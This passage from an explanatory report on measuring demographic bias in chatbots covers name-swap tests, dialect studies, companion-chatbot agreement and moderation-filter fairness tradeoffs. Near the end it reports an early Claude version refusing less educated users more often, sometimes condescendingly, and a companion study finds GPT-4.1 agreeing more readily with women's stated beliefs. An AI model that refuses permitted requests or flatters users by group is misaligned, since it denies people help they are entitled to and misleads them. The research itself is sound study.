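The subtraction also cancels out many of the judge's mistakes. Because the judge doesn't know the names, a false alarm is about as likely to count for the stereotype as against it. This helps when real cases are rare and false alarms could outnumber them. But opposite biases cancel out too. A model that followed stereotypes in stories and reversed them in career advice could have a net rate of zero, although the researchers rarely found prompts where the replies went against the stereotype.

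For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as the usual kind. The two would have been about equally common if names had no effect, so chance explains little of the result. Results from single prompts are still unreliable. ChatGPT's replies to the "ece" prompt differed between users called Ashley and Anthony, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the prompt.

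### Rare overall, more common in stories

Across random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested, which were o1-mini, o1-preview and four older GPT models (4o, 4o mini, 4 Turbo and 3.5 Turbo). All of these are now outdated. The rate depended heavily on the task and was highest for open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

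Rates also depended on how the model received the name. With GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name was in the memory feature as when it was in the custom instructions, possibly because ChatGPT added a message to the custom instructions telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. An operator that replays prompts should therefore supply the name the same way the live product does, because using a different channel could halve or double the measured rate.

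GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. In a separate analysis, they had GPT-4o look for any consistent differences between replies, harmful or not. It judged the reply to the woman's name to be in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half, and 50% would mean no difference. In stories, the reply to the woman's name used female pronouns for the main character more often in 52.7% of pairs.

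With 100,000 prompts, differences this small are statistically significant, but users might not notice them. The judge was also much more confident than people were. In one example, it was certain that one of two grammar corrections used simpler language, while people slightly preferred the other.

Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Comparing men's and women's names within each racial group showed that gender stereotypes were most common for White-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones. Separate totals for race and gender would not have shown this difference.

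To see where in training the bias changed, the researchers tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred replies. They used 18 tasks, most of them prone to bias, and a random sample of chats. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the finished models than before this stage. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes. The finished version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Other changes made after the first stage of fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement.

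### Did people agree with the judge?

Eloundou and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of crowd workers. For gender, they used 50 pairs of replies to public prompts, and they ran a similar test for race. For each racial comparison, they recruited equal numbers of workers from the two groups. They also tried other judges, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

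| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes were close to people's, and male and female workers gave similar ratings. For Hispanic and White names, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's only weakly, and Llama's correlation with people's ratings was twice as high. The low rates of racial stereotypes could therefore be partly due to GPT-4o missing some of them.

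Even the 0.86 for gender may overstate agreement in ordinary traffic. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the whole range of ratings, from clear stereotypes to clear reversals. Extreme cases are easier to agree on, but almost every pair in real traffic is close to zero.

### What changing the name leaves out

Because both replies in a pair answer the same message, the comparison misses harms that come from a user's dialect or typical topics, as the section on computing metrics explained. (The next section covers a study that uses topics as stand-ins for groups.)

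The researchers also replayed only the first message of each conversation. They couldn't replay the rest, because the user might have responded differently to a different first reply. The study would therefore have missed any stereotypes that build up over a long conversation. It covered only English text, names common in the United States, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The prompts came from paying subscribers, whose requests may differ from those of other users.

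OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, also reports that less than 1% of the name-based differences in replies reflected a harmful stereotype. Unlike the 0.1%, this figure excludes prompts for which the name made no difference. Anyone comparing chatbots on such figures has to check each figure's denominator.

### The same test in later system cards

In that summary, OpenAI announced that the method had become part of its standard tests. The later version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), is smaller and harder. OpenAI chose its more than 600 requests because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. The user now gives a name at the start of the chat, whereas the name used to come from a stored profile. The test compares only male and female names, so it no longer covers race. GPT-4o is still the judge, which helps keep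 the results comparable.

OpenAI divides the scores by ten before publishing them, to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. The table gives the scores before and after this division. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Published score | Score on the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |

The score fell by about 31% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 only as on par with the earlier models or slightly better. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the test can't clearly separate GPT-5.5 from either GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, the 31% fall may be due to chance.

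The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Read as a rate, 0.0088 is 0.88%, about nine times the 0.1% ceiling that the older models stayed within on random prompts. GPT-5.4 could be more biased than GPT-4o mini, but there are simpler explanations. The prompts may be much more than ten times harder than ordinary traffic, or a name may have more effect when the user has just said it than when it is stored in a profile.

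The choice of prompts probably also makes the newer models look better than they are. GPT-4o mini will have done badly on some of the prompts partly by chance, and any other model would tend to do better on those. Newer models may also have stereotypes of their own that appear on prompts outside the set.

The published series has gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't include the test, although the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, published two days later, does. The GPT-5.6 card described in the first section also includes it, but OpenAI doesn't report it among GPT-6 Astra's results on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment.

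### Education, English proficiency and dialect

OpenAI found no difference in quality between names, but in the 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues from the first section, models were less accurate when a biography presented the user as less educated or not a native speaker of English. These results are compatible because a biography can state a user's education outright, while a first name gives little information about it. The studies also measured quality differently. Poole-Dayan's team used multiple-choice questions and counted wrong answers. OpenAI had GPT-4o rate replies to everyday requests, many of which, such as a request for a birthday message, have no correct answer. When a reply does contain a mistake, a judge model can still rate it highly if it is fluent.

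The models in the 2024 study, which included GPT-4, are out of date. Current models get far more factual questions right, and a model that answers nearly every question correctly can't differ much in accuracy between groups. To test whether the disparity persists, researchers would need questions that current models often get wrong. This is still worth testing because a chatbot with memory can collect the kind of facts that the biographies contained. For example, a user might mention leaving school at 16 in one conversation and ask a medical question in another.

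Users reveal their dialect in every message, even when they tell the chatbot nothing about themselves. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues from the first section, native speakers rated replies to less favoured varieties of English 15% to 25% worse for demeaning, stereotyped or condescending content. This difference is far more noticeable than those OpenAI found for names. But speakers of different varieties may write about different things and judge replies by different standards, so the study isolates the cause less cleanly than changing a user's name does.

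### Does career advice change with age, gender and nationality?

Tone can also differ between user groups. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30 requests for career advice. Each request began with a sentence stating the user's identity, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The eight identities combined two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born or immigrant), and each model answered every request once per identity.

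Neither model refused any of the 240 requests it received. The researchers used word lists to measure how positive, polite and hesitant the replies were. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. The average was 0.40 for older US-born women, 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.77 for younger immigrant men.

The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words. But every average is a multiple of one thirtieth, to within rounding, which suggests that the figures are counts per reply. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedging words in 30 replies to older US-born women and 22 in 30 replies to younger US-born men, a difference of one hedging word in every three replies.

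Such small counts are sensitive to chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities for each model on several measures, without correcting for the number of tests. The smallest p-value they list is 1.2%, for the difference between older US-born women and younger US-born men. This difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 28 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.18%. They describe their findings as exploratory.

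Combining the identities gives somewhat firmer numbers. If the figures are counts, GPT-4 used 81 hedging words in 120 replies to younger people and 57 in 120 replies to older people. The difference between men and women was much smaller (73 against 65), so the hedging seems more related to age than to gender. Hedging more with younger people may be reasonable, since cautious advice can suit someone with little experience.

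The pattern also differed between the two models. Llama's replies were most positive for younger US-born men and least positive for older immigrant women. GPT-4's were most positive for older US-born men, and younger men were among the groups that received its least positive replies. An operator that switches models could therefore remove a disparity for one group and create one for another.

### Who gets agreement from a companion chatbot?

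Overly agreeable responses can do harm when people use chatbots for company and emotional support. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with three systems. Users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika donated 145 usable transcripts. The other 386 transcripts came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks.

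The language model Gemini 3 Flash sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress, a request for help or a statement of belief. It sorted each response into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with the user's belief. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response to each type of message.

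When users stated a belief, GPT-4.1 was 19 percentage points more likely to agree with women than with men. A toxicity scorer would not flag such agreement. Agreement can be pleasant and even correct, but Chu and colleagues cite research in which repeated validation strengthened people's beliefs, even after evidence had discredited them.

The table shows this result with several others. Its last column shows whether each difference remained significant when the researchers controlled the false discovery rate across 518 comparisons.

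| Chatbot | Users compared | Type of user message | Response | Difference | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Women with men | Belief | Agreement | +19 points | No |
| GPT-4.1 | High with low psychological risk | Distress with an outside cause | Follow-up question | −27 points | Yes |
| Replika | High with low psychological risk | Inner distress | Follow-up question | +26 points | No |
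| Replika | Strong with weak bond to the chatbot | Distress with an outside cause | Advice | +28 points | Yes |
| Character.AI | Strong with weak bond to the chatbot | Distress with an outside cause | Emotional validation | +22 points | No |

Psychological risk combines questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1's replies to high-risk users contained fewer questions about their problems, while Replika's seemed to contain more. This difference may reflect how the companies designed the products, but the comparison also mixes two kinds of distress and two very different groups of participants.

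The result for women and men is weak evidence. It was no longer statistically significant after the correction, and statements of belief were the rarest type of message. The researchers based their confidence intervals on conversations rather than users. Since each person in the GPT-4.1 experiment had three or four conversations, the true uncertainty is probably larger than those intervals suggest. The researchers left out non-binary users because there were too few.

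The study was also observational, so women and men may have stated different beliefs. A chatbot that agreed with reasonable beliefs and questioned strange ones would then agree with one group more often, even if gender had no effect on its responses. Counterfactual replay could test this by giving GPT-4.1 the same statement of belief from a woman and from a man. On Character.AI and Replika, the subject of the conversation affected the responses more than age or gender did. All five differences in the study that passed the strictest test for multiple comparisons also concerned the subject of the conversation.

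When users expressed inner distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question also fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Chu and colleagues found no change in the mix of user messages that would explain the decline. The decline could create a false disparity on an operator's dashboard. If group B joined recently and most of group A has used the chatbot for a month, group B will seem to get more attentive replies, even if both groups have the same experience in their first week.

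### Why the sizes differ so much

The measured differences range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 20. Much of this range comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI used the same signal throughout, a man's or woman's first name, and its figures run from under 0.1% on random prompts to almost 13% for GPT-5.1 on hard prompts. Random prompts include many requests, such as unit conversions, where a stereotype is unlikely to appear. Chu's 19-point difference covers only messages in which the user stated a belief. If, say, 2% of all messages did so, the difference averaged over all messages would be a fraction of a point.

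The results also depend on what each study counts as a difference. OpenAI counted only harmful stereotypes, whereas Amiri-Margavi's team counted every use of "might" and Chu's team counted every change in the type of response. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o mini's replies differed slightly by gender in length, simplicity and level of detail, but very few of these differences counted as harmful stereotypes.

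Studies also disagree about which groups models treat worse, especially when a model judges other people instead of helping the user. Eloundou and colleagues review several of these studies. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that being a woman raised the odds of a favourable decision by roughly 34%. In 2024, Haim and colleagues reported that language models discriminated against women and minorities. Morehouse and colleagues, also in 2024, found that GPT-4 associated jobs with genders, but that this had little effect when it evaluated cover letters. The letters GPT-4 wrote did not differ significantly in quality between groups, which agrees with OpenAI's result for names.

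These studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model can favour women in one kind of decision and still write stereotyped stories for them. OpenAI's political bias evaluation is also limited, because it varies the slant of the question rather than the identity of the user. An operator can't infer from these results how its own chatbot treats a particular group, but they are a reason to check open-ended writing, advice, statements of belief, and messages in dialect first.

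## What does a disparity say about its cause, and when is it a harm?

Suppose the operator has ruled out chance and errors in the scores and labels, and group B gets toxic replies in 0.60% of its conversations, against 0.10% for group A. The disparity is real, but it doesn't show why the groups differ or whether the difference is a harm. The chatbot may be reacting to who the users are, how they write, what they ask about or how hostile they are. The product may also be sending group B's messages to a different model. Each cause needs a different comparison to detect it and a different fix.

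| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same prompt with another name or stated identity | Effects of dialect and topic |
| Dialect or style | The same request rewritten in another dialect | Changes of tone or meaning in the rewriting |
| Topic | Users from both groups who ask about the same topic | Bad treatment of topics that matter mostly to one group |
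| Hostile input | Conversations in which the user did not start out hostile | Hostility that earlier bad replies provoked |
| Routing within the product | The same prompt sent to each model in use | A routing rule that itself treats groups differently |

### Identity and dialect

Counterfactual replay can test whether a model reacts to a user's identity, but the result depends on which signal of identity the operator changes. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled users' race through a first name, a stated identity, an earlier conversation or African-American English. The answers changed in far more similar ways for Black and White users with the same kind of signal (a correlation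 of 0.98) than for one group with different signals (0.66).

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly different disparities in opposite directions. A test using only one signal would have contradicted most signals on the direction of the racial disparity about a third of the time.

A user's dialect can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't associate that dialect with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo 2, one of the small models, to guess users' race, it never guessed "Black" from African-American English. Yet its answers differed more by dialect than the other two models' answers did. A model's guesses are an imperfect guide to what happens inside it, but this result suggests that OLMo 2 was reacting to the wording itself, which removing names from its prompts would not have changed.

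An explicit statement of identity has a stronger effect than most other signals. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on 24 combinations of task and attribute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the prompt included a real earlier conversation, and in 1 when the system's instructions gave a name. Few users state their race when they ask a question, so tests with stated identities probably overestimate the differences that users experience.

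Researchers study dialect bias with a matched-guise test, which compares a model's judgments of speakers of two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes two versions. The first uses texts with the same meaning, so only the dialect can explain a difference, which makes this version better for finding a cause. The second lets meanings vary as they do in real life. This is closer to what users experience, but the result also includes the effect of topics that go with the dialect.

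### Hostile users and hidden model switches

Users who send toxic messages are more likely to get toxic replies. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations from 2023 with high toxicity scores and traced how the most toxic message in each came about. In most cases, the user had written it, demanded it or provoked the model into writing it. Spontaneous toxicity from the model was rare. One user asked for a dialogue that was explicitly not erotic and got one with erotic elements. The models were mostly small and lightly moderated, so the proportions may not hold for current chatbots. Reviewers could still usefully sort flagged replies by whether the user demanded, provoked or hinted at them, or did none of these.

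An operator should not assume that users are always the source of toxicity. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of replies as toxic. But in April and May 2023, the first months of the collection, the rate was higher for replies than for user messages.

The timing of hostile messages can help show whether users arrived angry or became angry. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) compared 24 models on a public testing site from 2023. Harassment in users' first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% between models, while harassment after a reply ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the variation therefore came from the users each model attracted rather than how it answered them.

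An operator can make the same comparison between user groups, but the user has often talked to the chatbot before the conversation being studied. Someone whom the chatbot insulted last week may start this week's conversation angrily. If the operator excludes every conversation that opens with a hostile message, it may discard evidence of the harm it is looking for.

The product can also create a disparity by switching between models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company was testing a system that may switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. According to the news site The Decoder, users could learn of a switch only by asking. If group B discusses such topics more often than group A, the second model will write a larger share of the replies to group B. A disparity could then arise even if each model treats both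 groups alike.

To check for this, the operator needs to record which model wrote each reply. It can then compare user groups within each model and send the same prompts to both models. These prompts should go through the whole product, because results from a model's programming interface may differ from what users see, as Tonneau and colleagues note.

### Can a model tell who it is talking to?

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether topic or identity affects a model's advice more. It uses two collections of real conversations between language models and people who had reported traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset contributed 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

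The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation and recorded the answers of three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. The questions covered starting salaries, medical care, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts, with 50 questions in each area. Every user got the same questions, so only the earlier conversation could change a model's answers.

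Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but all were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360 and was at most $571. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal rights to 2.52 for benefits. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and the share of "yes" answers differed by up to 50 points.

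Comparing $360 with $20,000 understates how much group membership matters, because group averages always differ less than the most extreme individuals do. Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of PRISM users, which is fairer. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
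| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Users from the same group who discussed the same topic got recommendations about $1,500 apart. A different topic added about $180 to that difference, and a different group added between $3 and $14, so most of the variation came from something else in the conversations.

Topic explained more in the Community Alignment Dataset, where the topic labels were much finer. There, a statistical model based on topic, writing style and users' traits accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about budget travel or job searches led to lower ones. Some effects have no obvious explanation. For instance, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

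The researchers also used Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess seven traits from each PRISM conversation. They compared its guesses with a rule that always picks the most common group. Kimi beat the rule only on gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, below the rule's 73.2. Kimi never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

This is evidence against the idea that models give different advice mainly because they have guessed who the user is, but it isn't conclusive. Kimi was not one of the three models that gave the advice, and the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations also has far more information about the user than one short exchange provides.

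A model that can't guess a user's group may still treat groups differently, because people in different groups tend to talk about different things. In PRISM, younger people talked about job searches more often, and such conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that topic acts as a proxy for group membership. However, topic seems to explain only a small part of the group differences. Including it in the analysis reduced the influence of users' traits by an average of 14%, and by only about 7% in the PRISM results, where people chose their own topics. PRISM's topic categories are broad, so finer ones might explain more.

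Telling a model to be fair may not remove such effects. When the researchers instructed Llama and Qwen not to favour or disfavour any group, the number of significant differences fell from 13 to 1 on political questions. It did not change on salary and benefits questions, and the average salary gap went from $337 to $339.

### Small gaps in a consistent direction

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, had drawn a more alarming conclusion from a similar experiment. They wrote the questions that Neplenbroek's team later used, and asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B those questions after PRISM conversations. In some of the five areas, more than half the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models recommended lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users, and were less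 likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. But the largest average salary gap was just over $400, similar to the gaps that Neplenbroek and colleagues call minimal.

The results are compatible because the studies emphasise different things. Kearney and colleagues counted the questions that showed a detectable difference and asked which group each difference favoured. With thousands of conversations, even a small difference is detectable. For yes-or-no questions, they also measured the probability of a "yes", while Neplenbroek's team recorded only the answer. If the probability falls from 90% to 85%, measuring it reveals a difference, but the answer is still "yes".

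Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to change the answer. Their figures therefore don't mean that half of all medical questions would get different answers.

A small gap can still matter if it consistently favours one group, because it doesn't cancel out in a group's average the way differences between individuals partly do. If 100,000 people each asked for $360 a year less because of a chatbot's advice, the total would be $36 million a year less. For any one of them, though, the topic of the earlier conversation could matter more than group membership.

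The direction of a gap can also differ between models. Kearney's models recommended lower salaries to older users, while Neplenbroek's recommended slightly lower salaries to younger ones. In Weeber's tests, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Even within Kearney's study, the two models tended to favour the same groups on medical questions but opposite groups on legal ones. An operator therefore has to measure both the size and the direction of a gap in its own product.

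### What "controlling for" topic removes

Controlling for a factor means comparing only users who are alike in that respect, or adjusting the figures as if they were. This helps find a cause, but it can hide part of the harm. Suppose the chatbot gives toxic replies in 2.0% of conversations about a certain religion and 0.08% of all others, regardless of who is asking.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
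| Share of conversations about the religion | 1% | 27% |
| Toxic rate, that religion | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Toxic rate, other topics | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Overall toxic rate | 0.10% | 0.60% |

The disparity disappears once the operator controls for topic, because the chatbot treats two people the same way if they ask the same question. But members of group B still get toxic replies six times as often because of how the chatbot handles a subject that matters to them. Reporting only the controlled figure would make a serious problem look like a harmless difference in users' interests.

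Whether such a disparity is a harm depends on whether users asked for the toxic text. In the earlier example, group B asked for more stories, and stories drew more toxic replies than other tasks. The disparity reflects a difference in taste if the flagged text is villains' insults that users requested. But if the chatbot is adding slurs that nobody requested, the fault harms group B more, and fixing it will help group B most.

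Controlling for style has the same drawback. Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading level helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and task, and that African-American English lowered the measured reading level. Adjusting for reading level would therefore remove part of the effect of dialect, which may be what the operator wants to measure.

Sometimes the data can't separate two factors. In PRISM, the Black participants and the participants from Africa were almost entirely the same people, so Kearney and colleagues did not control for ethnicity when they compared regions of birth. An operator should report the raw disparity first, then the controlled figures as evidence about its cause.

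### When a difference is wanted

A difference in treatment is easiest to justify when the attribute changes what a good answer is. A question about overtime pay, for example, may need different answers in different US states. In a medical example from Weeber and colleagues, extreme tiredness and nausea would not be an emergency for most men but are symptoms of a heart attack in many women. A chatbot that told everyone with these symptoms to rest at home would treat men and women equally, but its advice would be more dangerous for women.

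Some differences by age are also deliberate. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies additional safeguards. A higher refusal rate for teenagers would therefore be partly intended.

A justified rule can still be applied to the wrong people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system placed some adults in the teenage version, and that proving their age could require an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an updated prediction can also move an account from the adult version to the teenage one. If such mistakes were more common among, say, adults who are still learning English, the age rule would create an unwanted disparity by language. An operator could check for this by comparing the share of adults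 the system wrongly restricts in each group.

Users can also ask for a different style. Someone who asks for a comic insult and gets one is not harmed in the same way as someone who gets one in reply to a medical question. It is harder to say whether a chatbot should adopt a user's dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in African-American English, even when the preceding text was in African-American English. Some users may prefer standard English and find imitation mocking, while others may feel corrected when the chatbot replies in standard English, so the operator could let users choose.

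Someone with little schooling may appreciate a simpler explanation, but refusing to answer or holding back information gives them less help. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* found that an early 2024 version of Claude refused less educated users more often, sometimes in a condescending way, and sometimes seemed to hold back information because the user was unlikely to know the subject.

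### When equal numbers hide a harm

Two groups can have equal toxicity rates and still be treated unequally. Suppose 0.10% of conversations in each group contain a toxic reply, but group A gets mild sarcasm and group B gets racial slurs. The operator could count each slur as ten sarcastic remarks, which would make group B's weighted rate ten times group A's. Choosing the weights is a moral judgment, so the operator should publish them alongside the unweighted counts. The same insult can also do more harm to someone who came to the chatbot in distress.

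A group can fare better on one metric and worse on another. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared prompts that stated a user's identity with prompts that suggested it through dialect. The models refused the dialect prompts less often but replied with more negative content. An operator that tracked only refusals might conclude that dialect speakers were getting the best service.

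The people worst affected may also be missing from the data. A group's toxic-reply rate can fall just because the chatbot has driven those people away, as in the earlier example of the dialect writers. To learn why they left, the operator would have to contact former users.

### Why a moderation filter cannot be equal in every respect

Many chatbots have a filter that screens users' messages. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that really are toxic, and its miss rate is the share of toxic messages that it fails to flag. Suppose a filter has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, but 1% of group A's messages are toxic and 5% of group B's are. These are the results for 100,000 messages from each group:

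| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic and flagged | 800 | 4,000 |
| Harmless messages | 99,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 200 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.20% | 1.05% |

A harmless message from group B is about five times as likely to be flagged as one from group A, even though the filter has the same precision and misses the same share of toxic messages for both groups.

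Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is unavoidable. If a share p of N messages is toxic, the filter correctly flags N × p × (1 − miss rate) of them. For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms, which is one for every four at a precision of 80%. Dividing the false alarms by the N × (1 − p) harmless messages gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

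For the two groups:

- Group A: (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 0.80 = 0.20%
- Group B: (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 0.80 = 1.05%

Only the first factor differs between the groups, so the share of toxic messages in each group determines the ratio between their false positive rates. A better filter would reduce the harm but not the ratio. At 95% precision and the same miss rate, the false positive rates would be 0.04% and 0.22%, so the gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.18 percentage points, but the ratio would still be about 5.2.

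The operator can make any two of the three measures equal for both groups, but then the third will differ. If group A's figures stay at 80% precision, a 20% miss rate and a 0.20% false positive rate, group B's would have to be as follows.

| Measures made equal | Precision for B | Miss rate for B | False positive rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80% | 20% | 1.05% |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | 95% | 20% | 0.20% |
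| Precision and false positive rate | 80% | 85% | 0.20% |

The second row would require a filter that separates toxic from harmless messages better in group B than in group A. In the third row, the filter would let through 4,240 of group B's 5,000 toxic messages.

### Which criterion should give way?

The best-known dispute over this question concerned COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. Chouldechova recounts that journalists at ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, defended it on the grounds of equal precision, because defendants rated high risk had about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Flores and colleagues argued instead for calibration, which requires every score, not just the high-risk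 rating, to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in each group.

COMPAS approximately satisfied both Northpointe's criterion and calibration, but its error rates could not also be equal between the two groups because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended.

A different criterion, statistical parity, requires flagging the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. It would also work badly for the moderation filter. If the filter could flag only 1% of each group's messages, it would miss 4,000 of group B's 5,000 toxic messages even if every flag were correct.

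Chouldechova argues that the effect of unequal error rates depends on how people use the scores. A group with more false positives suffers more undeserved punishment if high scores lead to harsher penalties, but being flagged may be a benefit if high scores lead to help.

The same distinction applies to a chatbot. When a flag blocks a message or suspends an account, the case for equal false positive rates is strong, because false positives penalize people who did nothing wrong. The main objection is that, without a better filter, the operator would have to set a higher threshold for group B and miss more of its toxic messages. But a miss usually does less harm in a private chat, where the recipient is a machine, than on a social network, where other users see the message. When a flag instead leads the chatbot to offer a helpline to someone in crisis, equal miss rates matter more. Equal precision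 is most useful to human reviewers, who need flags to be equally credible for each group.

Before accepting any of these compromises, the operator should check whether 5% of group B's messages really are toxic. If reviewers have mistaken the group's dialect or its reclaimed slurs for abuse, the true share may be close to group A's, and much of the conflict would disappear.

### Investigating an alert

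If an alert involves severe harm, the operator should restrict the faulty behaviour at once and look for the cause afterwards. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the checks that are cheap or that could invalidate the later ones:

1. Read flagged conversations from both groups. This may show immediately that users asked for the flagged text, or that the scorer misunderstood it.
2. Check the measurement. Rescore saved replies, compare the scorer's errors and the accuracy of the labels in each group, and confirm that the disparity is too large to be chance.
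3. Find out which model, safety settings and language version produced each reply. If the disparity disappears within each version, examine how the product assigns users to them.
4. Compare the groups within each topic, and separate conversations in which the user was hostile from the start. Keep the raw disparity next to these results.
5. Replay group B's prompts with different identity signals. Use at least two kinds, such as a name and an earlier conversation, because one alone can give the wrong direction.
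6. Rewrite some of the prompts in another dialect, and have speakers of both dialects check that the meaning is the same.
7. Decide whether the difference is a harm. Consider whether the attribute should change the answer, how serious the bad replies are and whether the people most affected have stopped using the product.

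## Where has measurement by group exposed harm in deployed systems, and what followed?

The best-documented cases come from account moderation, holiday bookings and housing ads. The chatbot studies described earlier measured disparities, but none followed one from discovery in live traffic to a remedy and its results. Facebook reportedly stopped its researchers soon after they found a disparity in Instagram's account moderation. Airbnb published a disparity in bookings and changed its product. Meta, formerly Facebook, worked to targets for housing ads that it had agreed with the US government.

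### Instagram's account removals

In mid-2019, Facebook researchers studied a program that automatically disabled Instagram accounts for bullying and other abuse. Users whose activity on the app suggested that they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled than users whose activity suggested that they were white, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, which summarises an investigation by NBC News.

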